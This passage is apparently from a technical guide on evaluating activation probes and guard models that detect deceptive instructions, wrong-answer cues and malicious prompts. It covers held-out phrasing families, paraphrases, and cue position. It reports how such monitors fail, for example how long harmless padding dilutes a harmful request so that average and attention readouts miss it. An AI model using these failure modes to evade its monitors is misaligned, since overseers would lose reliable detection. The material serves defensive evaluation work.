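In another test, he used the probe to rank cases by whether the model had obeyed the deceptive instruction. Only two of the five folds had enough examples of both obedience and disobedience. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 in one, slightly better than chance, and 0.080 in the other, an almost completely reversed ranking. Their average of 0.34 would suggest a mildly reversed ranking, which occurred in neither fold. It is better to report each family's score separately, identify the worst, and describe how that family differs from the rest.

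### The same medical questions in four registers

In a larger study, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) changed the register of texts while keeping their content. They took 500 medical exam questions from MedQA and paired each one once with its correct answer and once with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every question and answer in four registers, which gave 4,000 texts. The researchers trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested on the other 100 questions in all four registers.

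The table gives the mean AUROC over the four models. The last column shows the threshold (from 0 to 1) that best separated correct from wrong answers in each register for Llama-3-8B.

| Register | Example | AUROC | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" | 0.775 | 0.64 |
| Patient | "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?" | 0.728 | 0.97 |
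| Clinical note | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" | 0.631 | 1.00 |
| Colloquial | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" | 0.696 | 0.04 |

The mean drop in AUROC from the textbook register to the other three was 0.095, so much of the ranking was preserved, although clinical notes caused considerable trouble. The threshold did not transfer as well: in Llama-3-8B, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave 74% accuracy on textbook questions but only 60–65% in the other registers. Freezing the threshold along with the probe can therefore reveal a failure that AUROC misses.

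The size of the drop depends heavily on how the layer is chosen. The figure of 0.095 uses the best layer for each model and register, selected on the test questions. When Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto selected the layer using textbook questions alone, as someone who had never seen the other registers would have to, the drop was 0.160. This affects one of their main conclusions, that moving to MedMCQA, another collection of exam questions, caused a drop of 0.21, about twice the drop from changing the register. They used the layer selected on textbook questions for MedMCQA, and if the same layer is used for the register change, the MedMCQA drop is only about 1.3 times as large.

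Leakage made the drop look smaller in an earlier version of the test. That version included the training questions, rewritten in the new registers, and showed a drop of only 0.053 because the probe had already been trained on the same facts in textbook form.

Adding all four registers to the training data, while keeping the total number of questions the same, raised AUROC on the three non-textbook registers by 0.061 on average. This helps in building a detector, but those registers can then no longer be used to test it on unfamiliar phrasing.

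Even when the data is split correctly by question and register, all the families can share a shortcut such as answer length. Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, so a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts. A probe that relied partly on length would carry over between registers. The researchers repeated the experiment with the original exam answers, where counting words gave only 0.52, and the probes still averaged 0.653. Length therefore can't account for the whole signal, but 0.653 is well below the 0.775 on the rewritten textbook versions.

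According to the paper, none of its comparisons depend on answer length, because the same procedure produced all the texts. That claim is too strong for the comparison between registers, because a common procedure is what allows the shortcut to carry over. Results on MedMCQA also suggest a shortcut. The AUROC was 0.559 when Claude rewrote only the questions in the style of MedQA, and 0.727 when it rewrote the answers too. Something in how Claude writes answers, whether length or another habit, seems to help the probe.

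Repeating the register experiment with Gemini 3 Flash gave a mean drop of 0.079, close to the original result. But the training and test texts again came from a single generator. A better check would train on one generator's texts and test on the other's.

The strongest evidence against a pure shortcut comes from 84 questions that people had posted on Reddit. Claude again wrote the correct and wrong answers, this time as minimal edits of each other, and counting words scored only 0.51. The probes scored 0.695 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 on Llama-3-8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the two smaller Gemma models. At least in the larger models, the probes had learned something that carries over to questions written by people.

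### How much evidence a few families provide

Suppose the imagined detector faces eight families of 50 prompts each. The 400 prompts carry less information than 400 unrelated ones, because prompts from the same family tend to pass or fail together. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of prompts per family and r is the correlation between results within a family. If r is 0, results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and if r is 1, each family passes or fails as a whole. With m = 50 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 400 prompts carry as much information as about 25 independent ones. For a detector with 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is then about 12 percentage points instead of 3.

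Writing more prompts per family hardly helps. Writing 500 prompts for each of the eight families (4,000 in total) gives about as much information as 27 independent prompts, while writing 50 for each of 16 families (800 in total) gives about as much as 51.

The correction is small when the families are small. Yen had 67 positive examples about 63 different people, so almost every person appeared in only one. The confidence interval was 0.866–0.939 when he accounted for the grouping by person and 0.863–0.940 when he ignored it.

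A different calculation applies when every family passes. If a share p of all possible families would fail, the chance that k randomly drawn families all pass is (1 − p)^k. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the share of failing families:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The bound is 45% for k = 5 and 14% for k = 20. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 families, all passing. Even then, the calculation assumes a random draw from the phrasings the detector will meet, and nobody knows how to make such a draw. Researchers choose families they can think of, and probably miss the strangest ones.

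A pass also means less if a random direction would often pass too. Yen tested the conflict probe on 170 claims that Qwen2.5-7B had extracted from biographies with an altered year. The model had restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. At the last layer, the probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98, but the middle 95% of random directions in the same activations had AUROCs ranging from 0.09 to 0.91. If a family's positives and negatives differ in one systematic way, a random direction may separate them well by luck, in either the right or the wrong order. Scoring the held-out family with a thousand random directions as well shows how the probe's result compares with chance.

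### Confidence intervals for held-out families

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a score by resampling the test data with replacement and recalculating the score each time. The middle 95% of these scores gives the confidence interval. When the data come in families, the bootstrap should draw whole families. With eight families of 50 prompts, each new sample takes eight draws, each adding all 50 prompts from one family, so some families appear more than once and others not at all.

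Suppose the detector gets 98% right in seven families and 40% in the eighth, for 91% overall. Resampling individual prompts gives an interval of about 88–94%. Resampling families gives about 76–98%, because the weak family is missing from a third of the samples and appears three or more times in about 7% of them. The wider interval allows for families like the eighth being more common, or rarer, than in the test. But the bootstrap can't account for kinds of families missing from the test. If all eight families score 100%, so does every sample, and the interval has no width. In that case, the upper bound on failing families is more informative.

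The unit to resample depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto resampled questions and kept the correct and wrong answer to each question together. Their intervals therefore show how the results might vary with other questions in the same four registers, but not how they might vary in a new register.

Resampling test data keeps the probe and the split fixed, so the interval also leaves out the variation that comes from drawing a new sample and training a new probe. In the first run of Jayabahu's wording experiment, with 300 episodes, the final-layer AUROC was 0.965 and the bootstrap interval, computed this way, was 0.948–0.978. Later runs with 1,000 and 2,000 episodes gave 0.849 and 0.897, both far outside that interval.

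Rotating through the families also makes the probes' training data overlap, a problem Tsatsos warned about. If the families that the probes share contain a misleading clue, all the probes may learn it and make similar mistakes. Dividing the standard deviation of the eight scores by √8, as is common, treats the scores as independent and makes the interval too narrow. If the scores have a correlation of 0.3, the true standard error is √(1 + 7 × 0.3) ≈ 1.8 times what it would be if they were independent. A single rotation isn't enough to estimate the correlation.

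Researchers can avoid the overlap by training one final probe, freezing it and testing it on families never used in the rotation. This leaves less data for training, but all the results then come from the detector that will be used.

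## Writing paraphrases that share no vocabulary with the training data

A held-out phrasing family can still share words with the training data. If the training cues include "Deliberately answer wrongly", a detector that only matches the word "wrongly" will also flag the new wording "Answer this one wrongly, on purpose". To rule out exact keyword matching, the test needs disjoint-vocabulary paraphrases, which avoid every content word in the training cues.

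### Building the test set

The first step is to list the words to avoid. If the training cues are "Deliberately answer wrongly" and "Answer incorrectly on purpose", the list includes the content words "deliberately", "answer", "wrongly", "incorrectly" and "purpose". Reducing words to their lemmas, or dictionary forms, adds "answers" and "answered" but not "wrong" or "deliberate", which have their own dictionary entries, so the researcher has to add those separately. For a probe, the list also needs subword tokens. If the model splits "incorrectly" into "incorrect" and "ly", "badly" may share the token "ly". The paraphrases can still use tokens that are equally common in positives and negatives.

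A person or a language model then rewords the cues without the listed words, and a program checks that none has slipped through. The Jaccard index measures any overlap that remains. For two sets of words A and B, it is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The table compares three paraphrases with "Deliberately answer wrongly", counting content words only.

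| Paraphrase | Words in both | Words in at least one | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer this wrongly on purpose" | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| "Give a wrong answer" | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| "Make sure your reply misses the mark" | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The second score is too low because "wrong" and "wrongly" count as different words. Treating them as one gives 2/4, or 0.50.

The index can also be low when every word in a paraphrase appears in the training cues. If the cues contain 500 different words and a paraphrase consists of five of them, the index is 5/500, or 1%. Reporting the share of each paraphrase's content words that occur anywhere in the training cues would reveal this overlap. That share is 100% in this example and zero for a paraphrase that shares no vocabulary with the cues.

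The paraphrases in *The Confidence Manifold* fail both checks because they only add a stock opening. A five-word answer with "To be precise" in front still has an index of about 5/8, counting all words. The paper reports 17 times as much variance between correct and incorrect answers as between wordings of the same answer, but a high ratio is unsurprising when the wordings are this similar.

Writers who avoid the obvious words tend to use idioms and vague phrases, which can change the meaning. "Aim low on this one" could mean "give a wrong answer" or "give a modest answer". At least two people who don't know the labels should explain what each paraphrase means, and the researcher should drop any on which the readers disagree.

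The negatives should be rewritten by the same method as the positives. If a language model rewrites only the positives, a detector that responds to that model's style will appear to recognise the meaning. The negatives should also include harmless instructions, so that a detector that only recognises short commands doesn't pass. For example, "Answer in one sentence" could become "Keep your reply to a single line".

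### Why synonyms can still trigger a keyword rule

If a detector flags these paraphrases but not the rewritten negatives, it can't be relying only on words from the training cues. It may still be using soft keywords, because a linear rule learned from one word also applies to words with similar embeddings.

Suppose a model represents every word by two coordinates, x and y. The detector is trained on one positive word, "wrongly" at (3, 2), and one negative word, "briefly" at (1, 3). Subtracting the negative vector from the positive one gives the weights (2, −1), and putting the threshold halfway between the two words gives

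score = 2x − y − 1.5

The table applies this rule to four words that weren't in the training data.

| Word | Position | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrongly (training) | (3, 2) | 2.5 | flag |
| briefly (training) | (1, 3) | −2.5 | pass |
| mistakenly | (2.8, 1.6) | 2.5 | flag |
| inaccurately | (2.6, 2.2) | 1.5 | flag |
| politely | (0.8, 2.6) | −2.5 | pass |
| correctly | (2.9, 2.4) | 1.9 | flag |

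The rule flags both synonyms, although it uses no information about requests or answers. A word's score differs from the score of "wrongly" by at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the two words. The weight vector has length √5 ≈ 2.24, so the rule flags every word within 2.5/2.24 ≈ 1.12 of "wrongly".

The rule also flags "correctly". Embeddings learned from words' contexts often place opposites close together, because people use them in similar sentences. Adding "correctly" to the negative training examples would remove this error, but the rule would still flag the synonyms.

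Three controls help to show whether a detector has learned meaning or only soft keywords. The first is the baseline that averages static embeddings, trained on the same cues and tested on the same paraphrases as the detector.

The second control uses paraphrases whose words are far in meaning from the training words. For each content word in a paraphrase, the researcher finds the most similar training word by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. "Give a mistaken reply" would probably score high, and "Make sure your reply misses the mark" lower. If people agree that both kinds of paraphrase mean the same thing but the detector catches mainly the first, it probably depends on soft keywords. The language model may also misinterpret idioms more often, so the researcher also checks whether it follows the instruction in each paraphrase.

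The third control is a set of negative examples on the same topic, such as "Explain why pupils often give mistaken replies to this question". A soft keyword rule should score this sentence above "Make sure your reply misses the mark", while a detector that has learned the instruction's meaning should score it below. Pairs that keep the same words but change the meaning are a stricter test.

### Typical category words

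Researchers found both kinds of keyword rule a decade ago in work on pairs of words. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) examined classifiers that received the vectors of two words and had to decide whether the first was a kind of the second, as a cat is a kind of animal. The classifiers did well when the pairs were split at random into training and test sets. But words such as "animal" appeared in many positive pairs, so a classifier could learn to accept any pair that ended in "animal". When Levy and colleagues split the data so that training and test pairs shared no words, performance dropped.

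The new split showed that the classifiers had memorised words, but it did not force them to compare the two words in a pair. A classifier could still recognise an unfamiliar word as a typical category word, because category words occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. Levy and colleagues tested this by recombining correct pairs into incorrect ones, such as "banana" with "animal". The classifiers accepted these mismatches almost as often as correct pairs.

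### Inferring an abstract representation from low overlap

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) draw a strong conclusion from low vocabulary overlap. They gave language models a chat thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source, an analyst, described either a suitable statistical method or one that sounded impressive but didn't fit the task. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt to tell these descriptions apart in one field (venture capital, marketing or public health) and tested the probes in another. At layer 8, the AUROC averaged 0.83 for Qwen 32B and 0.92 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

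The descriptions of unsuitable methods had few words in common across fields, with Jaccard indices of 9.4%, 12.1% and 17.1%. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the probe relies on "an abstract representation rather than shared vocabulary", and that word overlap can't explain why it transfers between fields with AUROCs of at least 0.58. But 0.58 is the lowest of the 12 results and only slightly better than chance, so the averages are better evidence that something transfers.

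Even so, the overlap figures don't fully rule out that the probe relies on exact keywords. They cover only the unsuitable methods, but a probe can also use words that the suitable ones share. Even one shared word may be enough if it occurs in only one class. In both venture capital and marketing, only the unsuitable description gives the sample size after "n=", and only the suitable one contains "across". The probe on Qwen transferred best between these two fields (0.985 and 0.977), although the results for OLMo don't follow this pattern. These clues are unlikely to explain transfer to or from public health, where the suitable description contains "N=340" and not "across".

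Soft keywords could explain more of the transfer. The three unsuitable descriptions each use a term from econometrics (a heteroskedasticity adjustment, a Hausman test and a Sargan-validated estimator). These terms share no words but appear in the same textbooks, so a language model probably represents them similarly. Pradhan and Goley did not test this explanation.

Pradhan and Goley tested two simpler explanations. The unsuitable descriptions were shorter in every field, but after they removed the direction associated with prompt length, the probe on OLMo still averaged 0.79. They also trained a classifier on the density of technical terms alone. It averaged 0.333 between fields, because the unsuitable description had more technical terms than the suitable one in two fields and fewer in the third. Removing the direction associated with density left the probes at 0.93 and 0.89. They acknowledge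 that the probes may respond to whether the terminology fits the study described.

The small number of wordings is a more serious limitation. Each field had one description of a suitable method and one of an unsuitable method, varied only by the estimate and an optional conflict-of-interest disclosure. All the prompts therefore use just three pairs of descriptions. The results support the claim that the probe does not depend entirely on field-specific words. To show that the probe represents the quality of a method, the study would need several wordings per field, a static-embedding classifier for comparison, and methods that are suitable in one setting and unsuitable in another.

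### Whether paraphrases lie close together inside a model

The case for soft keywords is stronger if a model's activations depend heavily on wording. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured this with a triplet test. Each triplet consists of an anchor text, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that has many of the same words but a different meaning. For the imagined detector, the anchor could be "Deliberately answer wrongly", the paraphrase "Make sure your reply misses the mark", and the distractor "Never deliberately answer wrongly". A layer passes the test if

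d(anchor, paraphrase) < min[d(anchor, distractor), d(paraphrase, distractor)]

where d is the distance between two activation vectors after scaling both to the same length. If all three pairs were equally likely to be the closest, the success rate would be one in three.

Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning, and two models trained to produce text embeddings. Averaging activations over all tokens generally worked better than using only the last token's. Distractors caused errors at every depth, though less often in later layers. The two embedding models were almost perfect on factual statements in which the distractor changed a name. They often failed on image descriptions when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

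The study also used probes to recover each token's identity from its activation. This was easiest in the earliest layers, hardest around the middle, and somewhat easier again later. Performance on many tests of meaning also dipped around the middle, so a layer where words are hard to recover isn't necessarily a good one for finding meaning.

A layer that fails the triplet test can still support a good probe, because distance depends on every direction in the activations and a probe can use just one. Suppose the first coordinate mostly reflects wording and the second is positive only for instructions to answer wrongly. The anchor is at (10, 1), the distractor at (9, −1) and the paraphrase at (2, 1). The anchor is about 12° from the distractor and about 21° from the paraphrase, so the layer fails the triplet test. A probe that uses only the second coordinate still classifies all three texts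 correctly.

A model may also fail to recognise a paraphrase unless it processes both texts together. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) used sentence pairs chosen so that word overlap did not predict whether the sentences had the same meaning. Probes on a joint pass over both sentences outperformed classifiers given a separate embedding of each, even when those classifiers had 49,000 training pairs. Tests that use separate embeddings can therefore underestimate how well a model recognises paraphrases. Joint processing doesn't help an ordinary probe, though, because the prompt it monitors seldom includes the training cue for comparison.

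### Is the detector or the model at fault?

When a detector misses reworded cues, the language model may have failed to represent their meaning, or it may have represented it in a form the detector can't use. The researcher should check that the rewording caused the failure before choosing between these explanations.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on wrong answers, then trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52–0.59 on 106 reworded ones. Replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the questions into another language and back all gave almost the same result.

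Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depend on how the training questions were phrased, but probes that depended on TruthfulQA's phrasing should also have failed on MMLU, a set of exam questions on other subjects, where these probes scored 0.91–1.00. The nearly identical drops for three kinds of rewording also suggest that something else in the paraphrase test caused the failure. Zolfaghari compares the paraphrase results with cross-validated scores on the original dataset. Scoring the original versions of the same 106 questions with the same frozen probe and procedure would show how much of the drop came from the rewording.

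If the original probe fails because of the rewording, the next step is to train a new probe on reworded examples. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still in the activations and the original probe failed to use it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained probes on true and false statements altered by typos, extra punctuation, translation, or the inverted word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*. On the original statements in one dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Even with retraining, the AUROC generally fell as the statements became less probable under the model. Translation lowered the AUROC more than the small change in probability would suggest.

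Negation had no such effect. When Haller and colleagues trained and tested a probe on negated statements, it did as well as on the originals. Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) had earlier found, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, that truthfulness probes failed on negated versions of their training statements. Haller and colleagues infer that this failure came from the trained probe, not the model's representation.

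For the other alterations, Haller and colleagues blame the representation, since retraining didn't restore the score. However, their probes used only the last token of each statement, which both typos and inverted word order can change, so the information might have been available elsewhere. Asking the model whether each statement is true also worked less well on the altered statements. This method uses no probes, so it provides their strongest evidence that the model itself has trouble. They did not test natural paraphrases, because they considered it hard to generate these automatically without changing the meaning. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would handle synonyms.

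David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, show how much the readout position can matter. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, then added an average of 3.3 small typing errors near the end of each test prompt. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The table shows how many malicious prompts the probes detected at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Probe | Without errors | With errors |
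|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's message | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Same position, trained on prompts with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| End of a fixed text added after the message | 99.3% | 98.7% |

A typo rotated the activation vector at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, but about ten tokens later the relative change was less than 15% of that. David and colleagues therefore added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and trained a probe at its end, only on prompts without errors. This recovered almost all of the loss. The original position was the problem, since a more flexible classifier there lost 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the linear one.

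A separate check supports the view that the model still understood the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared three models' responses to prompts with and without errors, and judged that the models had interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of 594 pairs. Half of these pairs came from a much harsher test, with typos in every second word. In that test, the last-token probe lost 6.9 points, and a probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8. Averaging protects against a few errors near the end of a message, but not against errors throughout it.

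If neither retraining nor a different readout position helps, the model may not be computing the property for that prompt. Pradhan and Goley found such a case when they trained probes in one field to distinguish valid from impossible statistics and tested them in another. Counting reversed rankings as successes, the probes scored 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo when the models reviewed an analyst's claim on its own, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when the same claim was part of the four-source thread. Asking the model directly, as Wang and colleagues did, might not reveal such a failure.

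## Moving the cue to the beginning, middle or end

A position test moves the cue to another place in the prompt without changing its words. If all the positive training prompts begin with "Deliberately answer wrongly", a researcher can put that sentence after the question and check whether the detector still flags the prompt. This exposes a detector that responds to the first line, but not one that looks for the word "wrongly", because the word moves with the sentence. A missed prompt is hard to interpret, because the miss may come from how the detector combines tokens rather than from what it has learned.

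### Text that the evaluator appends

A cue at the end of a prompt is part of the text being examined, unlike the suffix that evaluators sometimes add before they read the activations. David and colleagues added such a suffix to protect their probes from typing errors. The suffix is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the label. Adding it changes where the probe reads but doesn't move the cue, so a probe's success with the suffix doesn't show that it would work with the cue in a different position.

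In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) examined which part of a suffix helps linear probes detect malicious prompts. They trained the probes on activations at the suffix's last token and tested them on datasets held out of training. All the suffixes had the same opening words and similar lengths. The table shows the average change in AUROC over nine datasets, in percentage points, for each suffix compared with no suffix.

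| The suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Asks the model to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Asks for a decision in prose | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Asks for a classification by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Asks for a classification by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Asks for a classification as "A" or "B" | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
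| Asks for a classification as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Each row adds or changes one element. The ocean fact isolates the effect of any extra text, and the request to read carefully isolates the effect of directing attention to the message. Grammar and length use a classification format with an irrelevant criterion, and "A" and "B" use the format with no criterion. Since the empty labels did about as well as the real ones on Llama and Gemma, David and Fomin conclude that the format produces the gain.

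The comparison shows that a suffix can help without mentioning malice. The format helps less consistently than the paper's conclusion suggests, since classification by length made the probe on Llama worse. The format also seems to matter less when a probe combines many tokens. With one such probe on Gemma, the ocean fact raised the AUROC from 90.8% to 95.3%, and the request to classify prompts as malicious or benign raised it to 95.4%. Naming the real classes mattered more at a strict threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate on Llama, it increased the share of malicious prompts caught by 19.6 percentage points, whereas using "A" and "B" reduced it by 8.4.

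A suffix that asks for a classification may cause the model to compute a judgement that it wouldn't have computed otherwise, so the result may not hold without the suffix. A position test should therefore use the same suffix, or no suffix, at every cue position.

### How a cue affects the tokens after it

In most language models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the tokens before it. In "Deliberately answer wrongly. What is the capital of France?", the instruction can affect the activations at every word of the question. If the question comes first, the instruction can affect only the activations at its own tokens and at later tokens, such as the markers that open the model's reply.

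A probe that reads the last token can draw on a cue anywhere in the prompt, but the signal may weaken as the cue gets farther from that token. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) used the last token to predict how concrete a noun is in its context. The predictions correlated with human ratings at about 0.98 when the noun came last and about 0.80 when other words followed it.

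Adding harmless text can also reduce the model's attention to the cue. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured this in six guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The share of attention that the token producing the verdict gave to a harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 when harmless text extended the input from about 250 to about 32,000 words.

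### Averages and maxima

A probe that averages over all tokens gives a cue less weight in a longer prompt. A 12-token cue has a weight of 12/60 = 0.2 in a 60-token prompt, but only 12/600 = 0.02 in a 600-token prompt. If the cue raises the score of each of its own tokens by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises by 0.2 in the short prompt and by 0.02 in the long one. If flagging requires a rise of 0.1, the detector flags only the short prompt.

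Position also matters if the cue affects later tokens. If the cue also raises the score of every token after it by 0.1, then at the start of the 600-token prompt it adds 12 to the total score directly and 58.8 through the 588 tokens that follow. This raises the average by 70.8/600, or about 0.12. At the end of the prompt, no tokens follow the cue, so it raises the average by only 0.02. The detector now flags the first prompt and misses the second, although its weights contain no rule about position.

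A maximum readout uses only the highest-scoring token, so harmless text can't dilute the cue. But every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tokens does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001, the formula gives 0.6% for 60 tokens and about 10% for 1,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the true rate is usually lower, but it still grows with length.

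An attention readout is a weighted average in which the probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. The weight of token j is

exp(q · hⱼ) / [exp(q · h₁) + … + exp(q · hₙ)]

where q is a learned vector and hⱼ the activation at token j. This delays dilution but doesn't prevent it, because the weights always add up to 1. If each cue token gets 50 times the weight of a harmless one, the 12 cue tokens have 93% of the total weight in a 60-token prompt and 51% in a 600-token prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they have less than 0.1%.

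Changing the readout after training can lower a detector's performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction at the last token of each text, then scored every token with it and took the maximum. Performance fell, which the paper attributes to the direction not transferring from the last token to the others. A probe trained at all positions might have done better, but the study didn't test one.

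### Long prompts in Gemini's production probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found both problems when building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

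| Readout | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, with 20 learned scores per token | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

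The average and attention readouts missed most long attacks, as expected from the arithmetic. The maximum readouts caught nearly all of them but raised many more false alarms. At this length, even a false-alarm rate of one in a million per token would flag 59% of harmless prompts if tokens were independent.

Kramár and colleagues chose the readout with ten-token windows for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window and takes the highest average, so text outside the window can't dilute the cue and a single stray token has less influence. Training the attention probe on long prompts gave similar results but took 22 times as much compute.

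These figures combine all three placements, so they show more about length than about position. They also don't show that the successful probes responded to the meaning of the requests, because the harmless long prompts were ordinary coding requests. A maximum readout that responded only to cyberattack vocabulary could have done well on this test. Kramár and colleagues did test harmless security questions, but only in short prompts and conversations. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of those short prompts and 11.48% of those conversations.

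Separate guard models have similar trouble with long inputs. Chen and colleagues inserted harmful passages into Wikipedia text at five positions, from the beginning to the end. As the inputs grew from about 250 to about 32,000 words, the average share of harmful inputs that the guards caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the researchers filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. They conclude that dilution reduces detection more than length does. But the comparison may understate the effect of length, because the copies give the guard many more chances to detect the harm.

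A detector can counteract the dilution by splitting the input into segments and flagging the whole input if any segment looks harmful. Chen and colleagues did this with a segment size chosen for each input length, and it improved the results of most of the guards they tested. Because this procedure takes a maximum over segments, false alarms can accumulate as they can with a maximum over tokens.

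Which cue positions are hardest for a detector depends on how it works. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) moved a harmful cue through prompts with increasing amounts of harmless filler, and several guard models did much worse when the cue came early in a long prompt. These guards classify the prompt at its end, so an early cue is further from the point of classification. In the averaging example, by contrast, an early cue was easier to detect because it affected more tokens. A guard based on a masked diffusion model, which isn't restricted to processing text from left to right, stayed close to its best performance at every position.

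### Why a keyword detector always passes

Moving the cue cannot expose a detector that counts words. Such a detector computes

score(x) = b + Σ v(w) × n(w, x)

where the sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary, v(w) is the learned weight of a word and n(w, x) is the number of times it occurs in text x. Moving a sentence changes none of these counts. The sum therefore stays the same, and so does the verdict. Since this is true of every text, the detector's AUROC is also exactly the same at every position.

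For example, suppose a detector gives "wrongly" a weight of 2.5, gives all other words a weight of 0 and flags scores above 1. It scores "Deliberately answer wrongly. What is the capital of France?" at 2.5 and flags it, whichever sentence comes first. The proof also covers TF-IDF on single words, averaged static embeddings and text length. If a classifier uses word pairs, its score can change slightly, but only because different words are adjacent where the sentences join.

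The proof doesn't cover probes on deeper layers, where activations depend on word order. It nearly applies to probes that average over tokens at the earliest layer, and these can still score well. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, such probes detected the introduced errors at layer 0 with an AUROC of about 0.91. The model has had little or no opportunity to combine the words at that depth, so a position test would reveal almost nothing about whether these probes detect meaning.

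A detector that understands the text might have to change its verdict when the cue moves, because the move can change what the cue means. If "Deliberately answer wrongly" comes right after "Translate the following sentence", it becomes text to translate. As with paraphrases, people who don't know the labels should check that each version still means the same thing. If a detector gives exactly the same score wherever the cue goes, that fits a keyword rule at least as well as an understanding of the text.

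Position tests are still worth running, because training can tie what a model learns to one place in the prompt. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) gives an example from model behaviour. The study trained models to ignore hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions, always placing the hint before the question. Every training method removed 80–100% of the tendency to follow harmful hints when the hint was also at the front in testing, but two of the methods removed only 14–28% when it came after the answer options.

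One of the trained models seemed to depend less on position, but mostly because it tended to answer D. A model that always answers D will seem to resist any hint that names another letter, wherever the hint appears. A detector that flags everything likewise passes a position test, so the test needs negative as well as positive examples at every position.

### Designing a position test

Each label must appear equally often at each position, so that neither predicts the other. For each cue, the researcher writes a matched negative with the same number of tokens. "Deliberately answer wrongly" could be paired with a harmless instruction such as "Answer in plain English", adjusted to the same length. The researcher then places both at the beginning, middle and end of the same surrounding texts. With 20 cues, 20 negatives, three positions and five surrounding texts, this makes 40 × 3 × 5 = 600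 prompts.

Prompts should have the same total length wherever the cue appears. If the researcher also wants to test length, each position needs both short and long prompts. Otherwise, a probe that fails on late cues in long prompts could be failing because of the cue's position or the prompt's length. The surrounding text should also vary, because a single text may help or hurt the probe by accident, for example if its last paragraph already contains an instruction.

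The probe also needs to read the same kind of token wherever the cue appears. If it reads the last token of the user's message, that token belongs to the question when the cue is at the beginning, but may be part of "wrongly" when the cue is at the end. A probe that has learned only the keyword could then detect it directly from that token. Chat models wrap each message in a template with fixed tokens, including a header that opens the model's reply. Reading from this header keeps the kind of token the same and places the readout after the whole message.

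*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared several of these template positions for probes that predict a model's preferences. On Gemma-3-27B, all of them worked better than averaging over the task text. The best position varied between models, so the researcher should choose among them using only training data and keep the same one for every test prompt.

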